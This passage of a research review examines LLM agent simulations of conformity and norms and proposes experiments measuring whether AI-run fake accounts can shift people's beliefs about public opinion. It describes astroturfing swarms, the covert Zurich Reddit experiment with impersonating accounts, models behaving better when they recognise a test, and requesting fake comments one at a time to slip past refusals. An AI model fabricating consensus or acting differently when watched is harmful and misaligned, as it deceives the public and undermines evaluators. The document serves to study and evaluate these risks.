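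Most of GPT-4o-mini's agents kept quiet, but on average they estimated that 66% of the group opposed the policy. That estimate correctly put their own side in the majority, so this isn't pluralistic ignorance in the strict sense. The average estimate was 49% for GPT-4o's agents and 42% for Kimi's. The paper also reports that only 0.1% of Kimi's agents estimated below 50%, which is impossible with an average of 42%, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

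The paper argues that simulations make norms look too stable, because human norms can collapse once someone speaks up. Its examples, such as the fall of the Berlin Wall, are famous because the norm did collapse. But Andreoni's six baseline societies of real students all kept a norm that had stopped benefiting them. Without a human group that had the same discussions, nobody can tell whether cascades in 0–48% of scenarios are too few.

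One result does look unlike human behaviour. GPT-4o's cascade rate was 64% when the dissenter mentioned that several people privately agreed, but only 25% when the dissenter claimed that an anonymous poll had found 80% opposition. In Riyadh, giving men an exact figure changed what they did. But the agents may have had reason to doubt a poll that one participant claimed to have run alone, whereas the Saudi men had just taken part in theirs.

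### Film ratings, letters and planted posts

In *Spiral of Silence in Large Language Model Agents*, Zhong, Fang and colleagues (2025) had 100 agents rate a film from 1 to 10, one after another. When agents had different personas and saw the average of earlier ratings, they started out divided, and then whichever side gained a small lead grew steadily. When they saw the average but had no personas, the early majority stayed almost unchanged. When they had personas but didn't see the average, neither side gained a lasting lead. These results show that agents follow a visible majority, but every agent had to give a rating, so the experiment couldn't test whether agents fall silent, the step that gives the spiral of silence its name.

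Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran a naming game like the one Centola's groups played. Agents met in random pairs and each picked a letter, gaining 100 points if the letters matched and losing 50 if they didn't. They remembered their last five meetings. Groups of 24 agents settled on a single letter, within about 15 rounds for three of the four models.

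Groups settled on some letters more often than others, even when individual agents had no initial preference. Agents running on Llama 3.1 that had to choose between Q and M started with M 51% of the time. After two failed meetings in which they had played M and then Q, they chose M 85% of the time, but after playing Q and then M, they chose Q only 45% of the time. Asymmetries like this accumulated until most groups settled on M, so testing one agent at a time would not have revealed the bias.

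The researchers then added agents that always used the other letter. The share needed to overturn the convention ranged from 2% (about one agent in a group of 48) to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group was using. In Centola's experiment with people, the tipping point was around 21–25%. Someone who used these simulations to estimate how many fake accounts could change a human convention could therefore get very different estimates depending on the model they chose. Flint Ashery and colleagues say that they don't treat the models as proxies for people.

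Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models may be reproducing material about such games from their training data. They showed the rules to 14 models, and most identified a coordination game and the best strategy, which was to repeat a successful choice. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answer that models following this strategy would have kept the established letter when a committed minority challenged it. They also found that the models treated the game as one against a single partner, not a population. The reply is fairly convincing about groups of models, but it doesn't show that those groups behave like people.

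Larger simulations don't solve the problem. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) describes a follow-up that replaced the running models with simple agents that copied each model's choice probabilities. Above a certain population size, every group that reached agreement settled on the same word. A researcher who got the same result in 100 such runs would have a precise measurement of one model's preference but no evidence about people.

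In August 2026, *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (Usman and Williamson, 2026) used a different simulation to examine whether a swarm of several accounts persuades more than one account or just reaches more readers. Twelve agents discussed a platform policy, such as labels for AI content, for six rounds. In half of the 448 trials, the researchers planted an argument that came from either one account or four. Each agent saw one planted post in every round after the first, so exposure was equal in both cases, at 12 × 5 = 60 views per trial.

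Usman and Williamson measured agents' opinions on a scale from −3 to 3. Four planted accounts shifted those opinions 0.06 points more than one account did in four small models, and 0.04 points less in three larger ones. Both differences could be due to chance, and the upper end of the confidence intervals was only about 0.13 points. But no agent saw two planted accounts agree in the same round, so this was a weak test of synthetic consensus. In Song and colleagues' study, people who faced three agents at once shifted their opinions more than those who faced one. Usman and Williamson also did not measure the agents' estimates of what others thought.

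Their pilot study shows how easily automatic scoring can fail. A keyword search found no agents repeating a planted false claim, although some had closely paraphrased it. Two AI judges gave the same label to only 43.6% of the agents' final positions.

### Conformity without a speaker

When a model changes its answer after reading that six people disagree, it may be responding to the people or just to an answer repeated six times. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, tested six small open-weight models to separate these two effects. After a model answered a question correctly, they showed it six lines asserting the same wrong answer and asked again.

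| What the model saw before answering again | Correct answers that became wrong |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7% |
| A wrong answer from six numbered people | 57.4% |
| The same wrong answer with no speaker | 66.5% |
| The same wrong answer from six experts | 79.4% |

A study that compared only the first and third rows would attribute 47 points to social pressure. The appropriate comparison is

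speaker effect = rate with a speaker − rate without one

which gives −9 points for ordinary people and +13 for experts. The models changed their answers about as often when the wrong answer came from a corrupted log file. In some cases, repeating one line was more persuasive than adding different speakers. Weaver's students, by contrast, responded more to different speakers than to repetition. A simulated audience could therefore react strongly to a fake majority for a reason that has little to do with majorities.

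These models had at most nine billion parameters, far fewer than current commercial ones. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou tested six recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (October 2026). The models chose a word to complete a sentence, both alone and after reading that up to ten participants had all chosen a different word. With ten participants, the share of answers using that word rose by 49 percentage points if the model sometimes chose it when alone, and by 30 if it was a close synonym the model never chose alone. The share did not rise if the word's meaning was far off. The effect grew with the number of participants up to five, then levelled off.

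Asch's students sometimes went along with answers they could see were wrong, but these models almost never did. A simulation might therefore exaggerate the influence of a plausible false majority and miss people's fear of contradicting an absurd one. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou had no condition without speakers, so repetition may also have contributed to the effects they measured.

Some evidence suggests that models also respond to social circumstances. Bito and colleagues had models vote on whether a banana or an apple should decorate a room. Four of the six models followed the others more often when the ballot showed names than when it was anonymous. A fifth, GPT-5.1, hardly reacted to names but conformed much more when the vote would affect a later evaluation. The others' opinions were the same in each version, so repetition can't explain these differences. The models may have learned from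 human writing that people are more careful when someone is watching. If so, they would be useful for suggesting hypotheses, but that wouldn't make the size of the effect realistic.

### Models compared with matched people

The most direct way to test a simulated person is to compare it with the real one. Pohl and colleagues had 391 people in the UK give their opinions on three topics, including universal basic income, read three Reddit comments on each, and then give their opinions again. Six language models predicted each participant's new opinions from that person's demographic details, personality scores and initial opinions, along with the same comments.

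With the real initial opinions, five of the six models showed no significant overall bias. Their predictions for individuals were still off by an average of 0.64 to 0.82 points on a five-point scale. When the models generated the initial opinions from the demographic and personality data, all six failed to predict the final ones. Many simulations of social media start with generated opinions, and even those that start with real opinions use their own output from the second round on. Pohl and colleagues call the resulting loss of accuracy "simulation drift", though they tested a single round and did not measure the drift.

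The models also chose neutral answers too often, and changed their opinions more often than people did but by smaller amounts. This matters for norms because the same average change can produce different majorities. Suppose 100 people all disagree with a rule. If ten of them move two points, from "disagree" to "agree", the average rises by 0.2 and the rule gains ten supporters. If 20 of 100 simulated people move one point instead, to "neutral", the average rises by the same amount but the rule gains no supporters. Ten supporters could be enough to start a cascade, which the simulation would miss.

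The models' rankings of which comments were most convincing were unrelated to the participants' rankings. This is a problem for using simulated audiences to predict which of several messages would influence people most. However, the comparison covers people's own opinions, not their estimates of what others think.

### Six conditions for a sound simulation

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) proposes six conditions that a simulation should meet before anyone draws conclusions about human groups from it. The last column applies these conditions to the study of pluralistic ignorance.

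| Principle | What it requires | *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ from one another | Different names, but no differences in personality |
| Interaction | Agents respond to one another, not to statistics from the researcher | Yes |
| Memory | Agents keep and update what they have learned | They see the whole conversation |
| Minimal control | The prompt does not dictate the result | Told to fit in, except in one follow-up test |
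| Unawareness | Agents can't tell what the experiment is about | Not tested |
| Realism | The researcher compares the results with data from people | No matched human group |

An audit of 576 simulations from 350 papers found that 91.1% broke at least one of six principles and only 14 simulations met all six. Six recent models correctly guessed the purpose of the experiment from its instructions in 65.2% of cases, compared with 50.8% for earlier models. The paper takes this increase as a sign that better models are less suitable as experimental subjects, but the earlier test covered only 39 papers, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

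The researchers repeated five simulations with corrected designs, because a simulation that breaks a principle can still produce a correct result. In one, about the spread of fake news, the original prompt had told agents to show confirmation bias. Without that instruction, the share who believed the news fell from 56% to 33%. In another, agents had read how many others chose each answer. They changed their own answers less often when they had to learn this from a conversation instead. A result about the growth of friendship networks still held after the corrections, although the original design had broken three principles.

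Mistakes can also come from parts of a simulation other than the prompts. In *The Silicon Society Cookbook* (2026), opinions seemed to change less in larger populations, but the researchers consider this trend very likely an artefact. They surveyed the agents every 250 steps regardless of population size. If one agent acts at each step, nearly all of 256 agents could act between surveys, but at most a quarter of 1,024 could.

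### What simulations can screen

Simulations are most useful for questions about the AI agents. An evaluator can test whether a model will run 20 fake accounts, keep their life stories consistent, and vary its arguments without needing a human audience. A trial run can also reveal a faulty survey schedule or scoring program before anyone recruits participants. When AI agents work together in real systems, experiments on groups of agents are direct evidence about those groups.

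Using simulations to rank messages or strategies by their likely effect on people is riskier. Suppose an evaluator has 20 strategies for making the evening rule look popular and can test only six on people. The evaluator could use a simulation to pick the four that look strongest, but should also test two from the bottom of the ranking. If those two work just as well, the ranking has failed. Given Pohl's results on convincing comments, this is quite possible, so a strategy that failed in a simulation may still work on people.

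A simulation can't currently estimate how many people would change their beliefs, how many accounts that would take, or how long the change would last. If 100 simulated staff lower their estimate of opposition to the rule by 20 points, the real staff might lower theirs by the same amount, by two points, or not at all. An evaluator would need results from real groups on similar questions to predict the real change, and nobody has yet published such results for perceived consensus.

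## How to measure a model's power to shift perceived consensus

To find out whether AI agents can change what people think others believe, researchers would have to hide agents among people and then ask those people about everyone else's views. Published studies have used most parts of this experiment separately, but combining them is still a proposal.

### What to ask participants

Suppose researchers invent a plan to close a town's main street to cars on Sundays. They describe it to 1,000 people in an anonymous survey, and 70% oppose it. New participants from the same population then read about the plan, give their own opinion, and guess how many of every 100 people in the survey opposed it. After reading an online discussion, they answer both questions again. Finally, they can post a comment under their own name, which shows whether opponents still speak up.

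Participants should guess the result of a finished survey rather than what people think now. If asked about current opinion, participants persuaded by the discussion might reasonably change their guesses because they expect other readers to have been persuaded too. The survey result is fixed, so the discussion can change only what participants believe about it.

Donati and Song (2026), in *The Influence of the Vocal Few*, paid participants for accurate guesses and recorded these separately from attitudes and donations. Their quadratic scoring rule pays, in dollars,

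1 − (*q* − *p*)²

where *q* is the guess and *p* the true share. Someone who is unsure earns most on average by stating the average of what they believe. If 60% and 80% seem equally likely, a guess of 70% always loses 1 cent. A guess of 60% loses either nothing or 4 cents, an average of 2.

The rule is fair, but small errors barely reduce the payment. Researchers could instead offer $5 for any guess within three points of the truth, although this rewards guessing the most likely range rather than the average. Bursztyn and Yang found that payment didn't systematically change people's errors about others. It may be most useful for discouraging people from treating the question as another chance to support their own side.

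### Five groups

The researchers assign participants at random to five groups, which differ only in what they read between the two guesses.

| Group | What participants read |
|---|---|
| No messages | Ten posts about an unrelated subject |
| Representative mix | Ten people's messages, seven against the plan and three for it |
| One voice | Ten arguments for the plan from one account |
| Many voices | The same ten arguments from ten accounts |
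| Many voices, disclosed as AI | The same as the last group, with a notice that one AI model wrote everything and no resident holds these views |

The first group shows how much guesses change when people simply answer twice. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) used a similar control group, whose members talked to an AI about a neutral topic. Unlike an empty screen, a neutral conversation keeps the time and effort similar across groups.

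Comparing participants who see many voices with participants who see no messages gives the swarm's total effect. But real forums are rarely silent, so a representative mix of messages is often a better comparison. If participants start by guessing that 50% oppose the plan, an honest discussion should raise their guess towards the true figure of 70%. A swarm that kept their guess at 50% would seem harmless compared with no messages, even though it had stopped people from learning the truth. Donati and Song had a mixed condition on Facebook, with one supportive and one opposing comment, but dropped it from their survey to gain statistical power. An even split is also representative only when opinion is evenly divided.

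Because the arguments are identical, any difference in effect between one voice and many comes from the number of people who seem to agree. Weaver and colleagues made this comparison with supposed homeowners, and Song and colleagues made it with agents that participants knew were artificial. The final group tests whether readers can discount the crowd once they know nobody is behind it, which Gallegos and colleagues' experiment with labels left open.

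These comparisons could still measure only the effect of an apparent crowd and not that of a particular model, since ten statements by a competent copywriter might work just as well. To evaluate a particular model, a researcher should therefore repeat the many-voices condition with texts from an older model and from people given the same task. After their second guess, participants should also estimate how many different people wrote the messages. If most say three, the model's messages did not read as the work of ten people.

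### More agents, later guesses and a correction

In a real discussion, agents would be mixed in with people. If 70% of human messages oppose the plan and agents write a share *a* of all messages, all in favour, the visible opposition is

*v* = 0.70 × (1 − *a*)

If 70% of human messages support a view and all agent messages oppose it, the share of visible messages supporting the view is 63% when agents write 10% of the messages and 42% when they write 40%. It drops below half when agents write about 29%. Testing agent shares of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% would show whether participants' guesses about support fall steadily or drop suddenly once most visible messages oppose the view.

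Testing only two shares of AI agents in a group would not be enough. In the description game that Chen and colleagues ran, agreement rose, fell and rose again as the share of agents grew, though they ran only one group at each share. In groups where a third of the members were agents, telling the agents to stick to their own wording made the final descriptions 9.6% less similar than they were with neutral agents. An evaluator therefore has to keep the instructions the same while changing the share.

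Participants should estimate others' opinions again after a week and after a month, because any shift may fade. In a side experiment in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), people who discussed social media with a chatbot that painted it favourably ended up 0.168 standard deviations more positive about it than people who got a balanced account. Three weeks later the difference was 0.101, about 60% of the original. These were people's own attitudes, and shifts in their estimates of others' opinions might fade faster or more slowly.

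After the one-week guess, a random half of the many-voices group would see the true survey result. The other half would not, which would show how much of the error disappears without correction. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) is a partial precedent because its participants rated their belief before the conversation, just after it, and again after the researchers told them the truth.

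### How many participants

The number of people needed in each group is

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *σ*² / *δ*²

where *σ* is the standard deviation of the guesses and *δ* is the smallest shift the researchers want to detect. The value 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a shift of that size if it exists. With a standard deviation of 22 points and a shift of 4, the answer is about 475 people per group, or 2,375 for all five.

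The formula roughly matches the plan that Donati and Song registered before their survey. They calculated that 4,800 people in three groups, or 1,600 per group, would give 80% power to detect an effect of 0.10 standard deviations. The formula gives about 1,570 per group. For more complicated designs, researchers can simulate the experiment many times and count how often it detects the effect. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) used this method to set its sample size.

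The first guess can make the test cheaper. If it correlates with the second at 0.6 and the analysis adjusts for it, the required number falls by 0.6², or 36%, to about 304 per group. But several things push the number up:

- The most informative comparison may involve a smaller effect. Detecting a 2-point difference between one voice and many voices takes four times as many people, about 1,900 per group.
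- Some participants will not return. If 80% come back after a month, researchers have to recruit 594 to keep 475. Losses can be much worse on an unfamiliar platform. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (2026) uses data from an experiment in which only 86 of 225 recruits actively took part.
- People who talk to one another become more alike, so each adds less information. The required number then grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the size of a discussion group and *ρ* is how strongly its members' guesses resemble each other. With groups of 20 and a *ρ* of 0.05, 475 people become 926, or 47 discussion groups per condition.

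A sensible first study would have each participant read fixed messages alone, so that participants couldn't influence one another. If the messages had an effect, a later study could use live discussions, in which agents can answer objections.

### Reading a result

Suppose the test produces these invented results, with 475 people in each group and a standard deviation of 22 points for the changes.

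| Group | Change in estimated opposition (points) | Participants who oppose the plan afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | 0 | 70% |
| Representative mix | +6 | 70% |
| One voice | −5 | 67% |
| Many voices | −11 | 66% |
| Many voices, disclosed as AI | −3 | 67% |

The ten accounts lowered estimates by 11 points compared with no messages, and by 17 compared with an honest discussion. A single account making the same arguments lowered them by 5 points compared with no messages, so the appearance of nine more people added the other 6. The margin of error for a difference between two groups is about 2.8 points, so the extra accounts lowered estimates by roughly 3 to 9 points. Disclosure removed most of the shift.

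The data don't show whether the agents changed private opinion as well as perceived consensus. Opposition was 4 points lower in the many-voices group than in the group without messages, but the margin of error for this yes-or-no question is about 6 points, so the agents may have changed nobody's opinion or lowered opposition by as much as 10 points. Detecting a true 4-point drop would take about 2,100 people per group. A scale from 0 to 100, answered before and after, would be more sensitive.

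The average change also doesn't show whose guesses moved. If the agents pushed many guesses from 55% to 44%, opponents who had thought they were in the majority would now think they were outnumbered. After an equal drop from 90% to 79%, everyone would still know which side had the majority. Researchers should therefore report how many people's guesses crossed 50%, and whether those people became less willing to comment publicly.

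Suppose that after a month the uncorrected half of the many-voices group is still 5 points below the group without messages, and the corrected half is 1 point below it. Nearly half of the original shift has lasted without correction, and the correction seems to have removed most of what was left. But each half has only about 237 people, so the 4-point difference between them is barely larger than its margin of error. If the effect of correction matters, the many-voices group should be twice as large from the start.

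### Tests without an audience

An evaluator can run some tests on a model before recruiting participants. These tests show what the model will write, but not whether people would believe it. Three proposed tests, all building on published work, directly concern perceived consensus.

The first test measures how accurately the model reports public opinion. The evaluator shows the model the survey in which 70% opposed the plan and asks how many people oppose it. In a separate conversation, the evaluator gives the model the same survey and the goal of winning support for the plan, and a simulated resident asks the same question. If the model answers 70% in the first case and 40% in the second, ignorance can't explain the wrong answer. On real issues, the evaluator can leave out the survey and compare the model's answers with good recent polls. That would also reveal honest errors, which matter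 because users may believe those too.

The second test measures whether a model refuses to write in the voices of many invented people. The requests could start with one supportive comment, move on to comments by 20 different residents, and end with a request that states the comments are meant to deceive a town council. The test also needs harmless versions, such as a novelist's request for 20 villagers arguing about a road, because otherwise a model that refuses everything would get the best score. The evaluator should also request each of the 20 comments in a separate conversation. A model that refuses the batch may well write every comment one at a time, so refusals can offer only limited protection.

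In the third test, the model tries to win support for the plan. It has access to the survey but no instructions about how to describe other people's views. The evaluator counts how often it falsely claims that most people agree. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) provides a starting point. It analysed 1,532 comments that AI agents had secretly posted on Reddit and found that 238 (15.5%) appealed to what broader social groups supposedly believe or expect. Neither this category nor the "social conformity pressure" that Akbulut and colleagues counted distinguishes true appeals from false ones, so the evaluator would have to check each claim against the survey.

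Even if a model makes no false claim of this kind in 1,000 independent conversations, the true rate could be as high as about 0.3%. At that rate, the model would make about 3,000 such claims in a million similar conversations.

### When the model recognises the test

A model that notices it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Let *a* be the share of test cases it recognises. The refusal rate that the evaluator sees is

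*r* = *a* × *r*(recognised) + (1 − *a*) × *r*(unrecognised)

If the model refuses 95% of the requests it thinks are tests and 40% of the others, and it correctly identifies 80% of the evaluator's test requests as tests, the evaluator records a refusal rate of 84%. The rate in real use might be close to 40%.

The distortion can also go the other way. A model may agree to create 20 fake residents because the town is obviously invented and nobody could be harmed, but refuse the same request about a real council. Using a fictitious issue protects human participants, but it makes this test harder to interpret.

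Models will probably often recognize that they are being tested. In *The PIMMUR Principles*, recent models identified the purpose of about 65% of the experiments from the instructions alone. Evaluators can make the test cases more realistic, for instance by placing the request within an ordinary day's work at a communications agency. They can also compare conversations where the model mentions a possible test with those where it doesn't, although a model may detect a test without mentioning it. Records of real use would be the best check, but usually only the company that runs the model has them.

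Human participants can also guess a study's purpose and give the answers they think the researchers want. To guard against this, Donati and Song stressed that the study was non-partisan, included statements from both sides, collected no names, and showed everyone the same posts, so that only the comments differed.

### From required reading to ordinary use

Unlike forum users, participants in the five groups have to read the messages. The main experiment by Velez and colleagues suggests that this difference matters a great deal. They built a chatbot that 3,160 people used as an ordinary assistant for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each user's view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Another group had an unmodified chatbot and then a single, openly persuasive conversation on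 the subject.

The openly persuasive conversation shifted attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, while eight weeks of quiet persuasion shifted them by 0.034, which is barely distinguishable from zero. The second effect was small partly because exposure was low. Even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy, the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the subject. But low exposure doesn't explain the whole difference. Being in that group raised the share of people who received at least one argument by 51 percentage points, and dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 on those people. That is still only a fifth of the open conversation's effect, so a passing mention seems to be much weaker than a sustained argument.

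The study measured people's own attitudes, and it tested one assistant rather than a crowd. A swarm also doesn't have to wait for a suitable opening, because it can comment under a post that people are already reading. The study is still a strong reason not to apply a laboratory result directly to a country. If ten fake accounts move their readers by 11 points and 5% of the population reads them, the average shift across the population is about half a point. Velez's results suggest that casual readers would move less than 11 points.

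A closed platform built for research is a middle option between requiring people to read messages and running the study on a live forum. The app in *Can Platform Design Encourage Curiosity?* (2026) started every participant with the same invented profiles, posts and comments. Researchers could let people browse such an app freely for several weeks and record which messages each person saw. They should then report the effect on everyone in a group as well as on those who read the messages.

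Using an invented issue also biases the results, because participants know nothing about other people's views on it. Ten comments may therefore sway them more than they would on a familiar issue, as Weaver's results with an invented party suggest. The findings would apply best to new local questions, and an evaluator could add one familiar issue to see how much smaller the effect is.

The precautions that make a study ethical can also weaken its agents. For an experiment with people, *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) changed its agents' instructions to keep them honest and non-deceptive. Agents under that rule couldn't pose as residents. One way around this is to use fixed messages that researchers have checked in advance. Participants still see a false crowd, but no agent can improvise a harmful lie.

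### Consent and the Zurich experiment

Between November 2024 and March 2025, University of Zurich researchers tested AI persuasion on users of r/ChangeMyView without their consent. On this Reddit forum, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind. The researchers' AI-run accounts posted more than 1,500 comments. According to Jaidka and Ahmed, other language models inferred some users' gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics so that the replies could be tailored to them. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others.

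The researchers told the forum's moderators only after the experiment had ended, and the moderators informed the users in April 2025. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning. Its ethics committee had recommended changes beforehand, but the university said such recommendations are "not legally binding", according to 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*. The researchers decided not to publish their results.

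They argued that disclosure would have made the study impossible, that they had checked every comment for harm, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. Telling people which comments came from AI would have spoiled the experiment, but asking for consent doesn't require identifying them. Velez's participants knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive material, yet the experiment was still far closer to ordinary use than a single paid chat is.

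The Zurich design was also poorly suited to studying perceived consensus. The 1,532 comments that Jaidka and Ahmed analysed were spread over 1,515 discussions, so readers rarely saw two of the agents agree. A delta records a change in someone's own view, not in what they think other people believe. A covert study of synthetic consensus would have to put many agents into the same discussion, which would mislead more people about their own community.

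Those people would be hard to reach with a correction, because researchers can contact the users who replied but not everyone who read the comments and left. Even a successful correction can do harm, because members who learn that some fellow members were fake may start to doubt the rest. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University raised this concern about r/ChangeMyView, asking whether people would still trust that they weren't talking to bots.

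Trott, in *Informed consent is central to research ethics*, explains that deception is usually acceptable only if the study has high value and poses no physical or psychological risk, and if researchers tell participants the truth immediately afterwards. The bioethicist Samia Hurst says in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) that participants have to know about potential risks "even if those risks are low". Oda and colleagues show that a milder field experiment can get approval. They also studied Reddit users without telling them, but they gave users awards instead of posting arguments, and they excluded forums and posts about sensitive subjects such as politics and mental health.

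Participants in a test of perceived consensus could give general consent to join a discussion in which some accounts may be AI and some information may be false and not corrected until the end. This makes people more suspicious, but it affects all the groups, so comparisons between them remain useful. The one-month follow-up is harder to justify because it delays telling participants the truth. Using an invented plan limits the harm, since nobody will vote on it. Researchers should explain the deception straight away to anyone who drops out.

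The explanation at the end has to correct participants' beliefs about what other people think, as well as reveal the fake accounts. Akbulut and colleagues used a video, a text and a compulsory quiz to make sure participants understood what had been invented. In the Sunday street study, participants should learn that 70% of the people surveyed opposed the plan and then give one last guess. If the average guess is still well below 70%, the researchers should explain further before participants leave.
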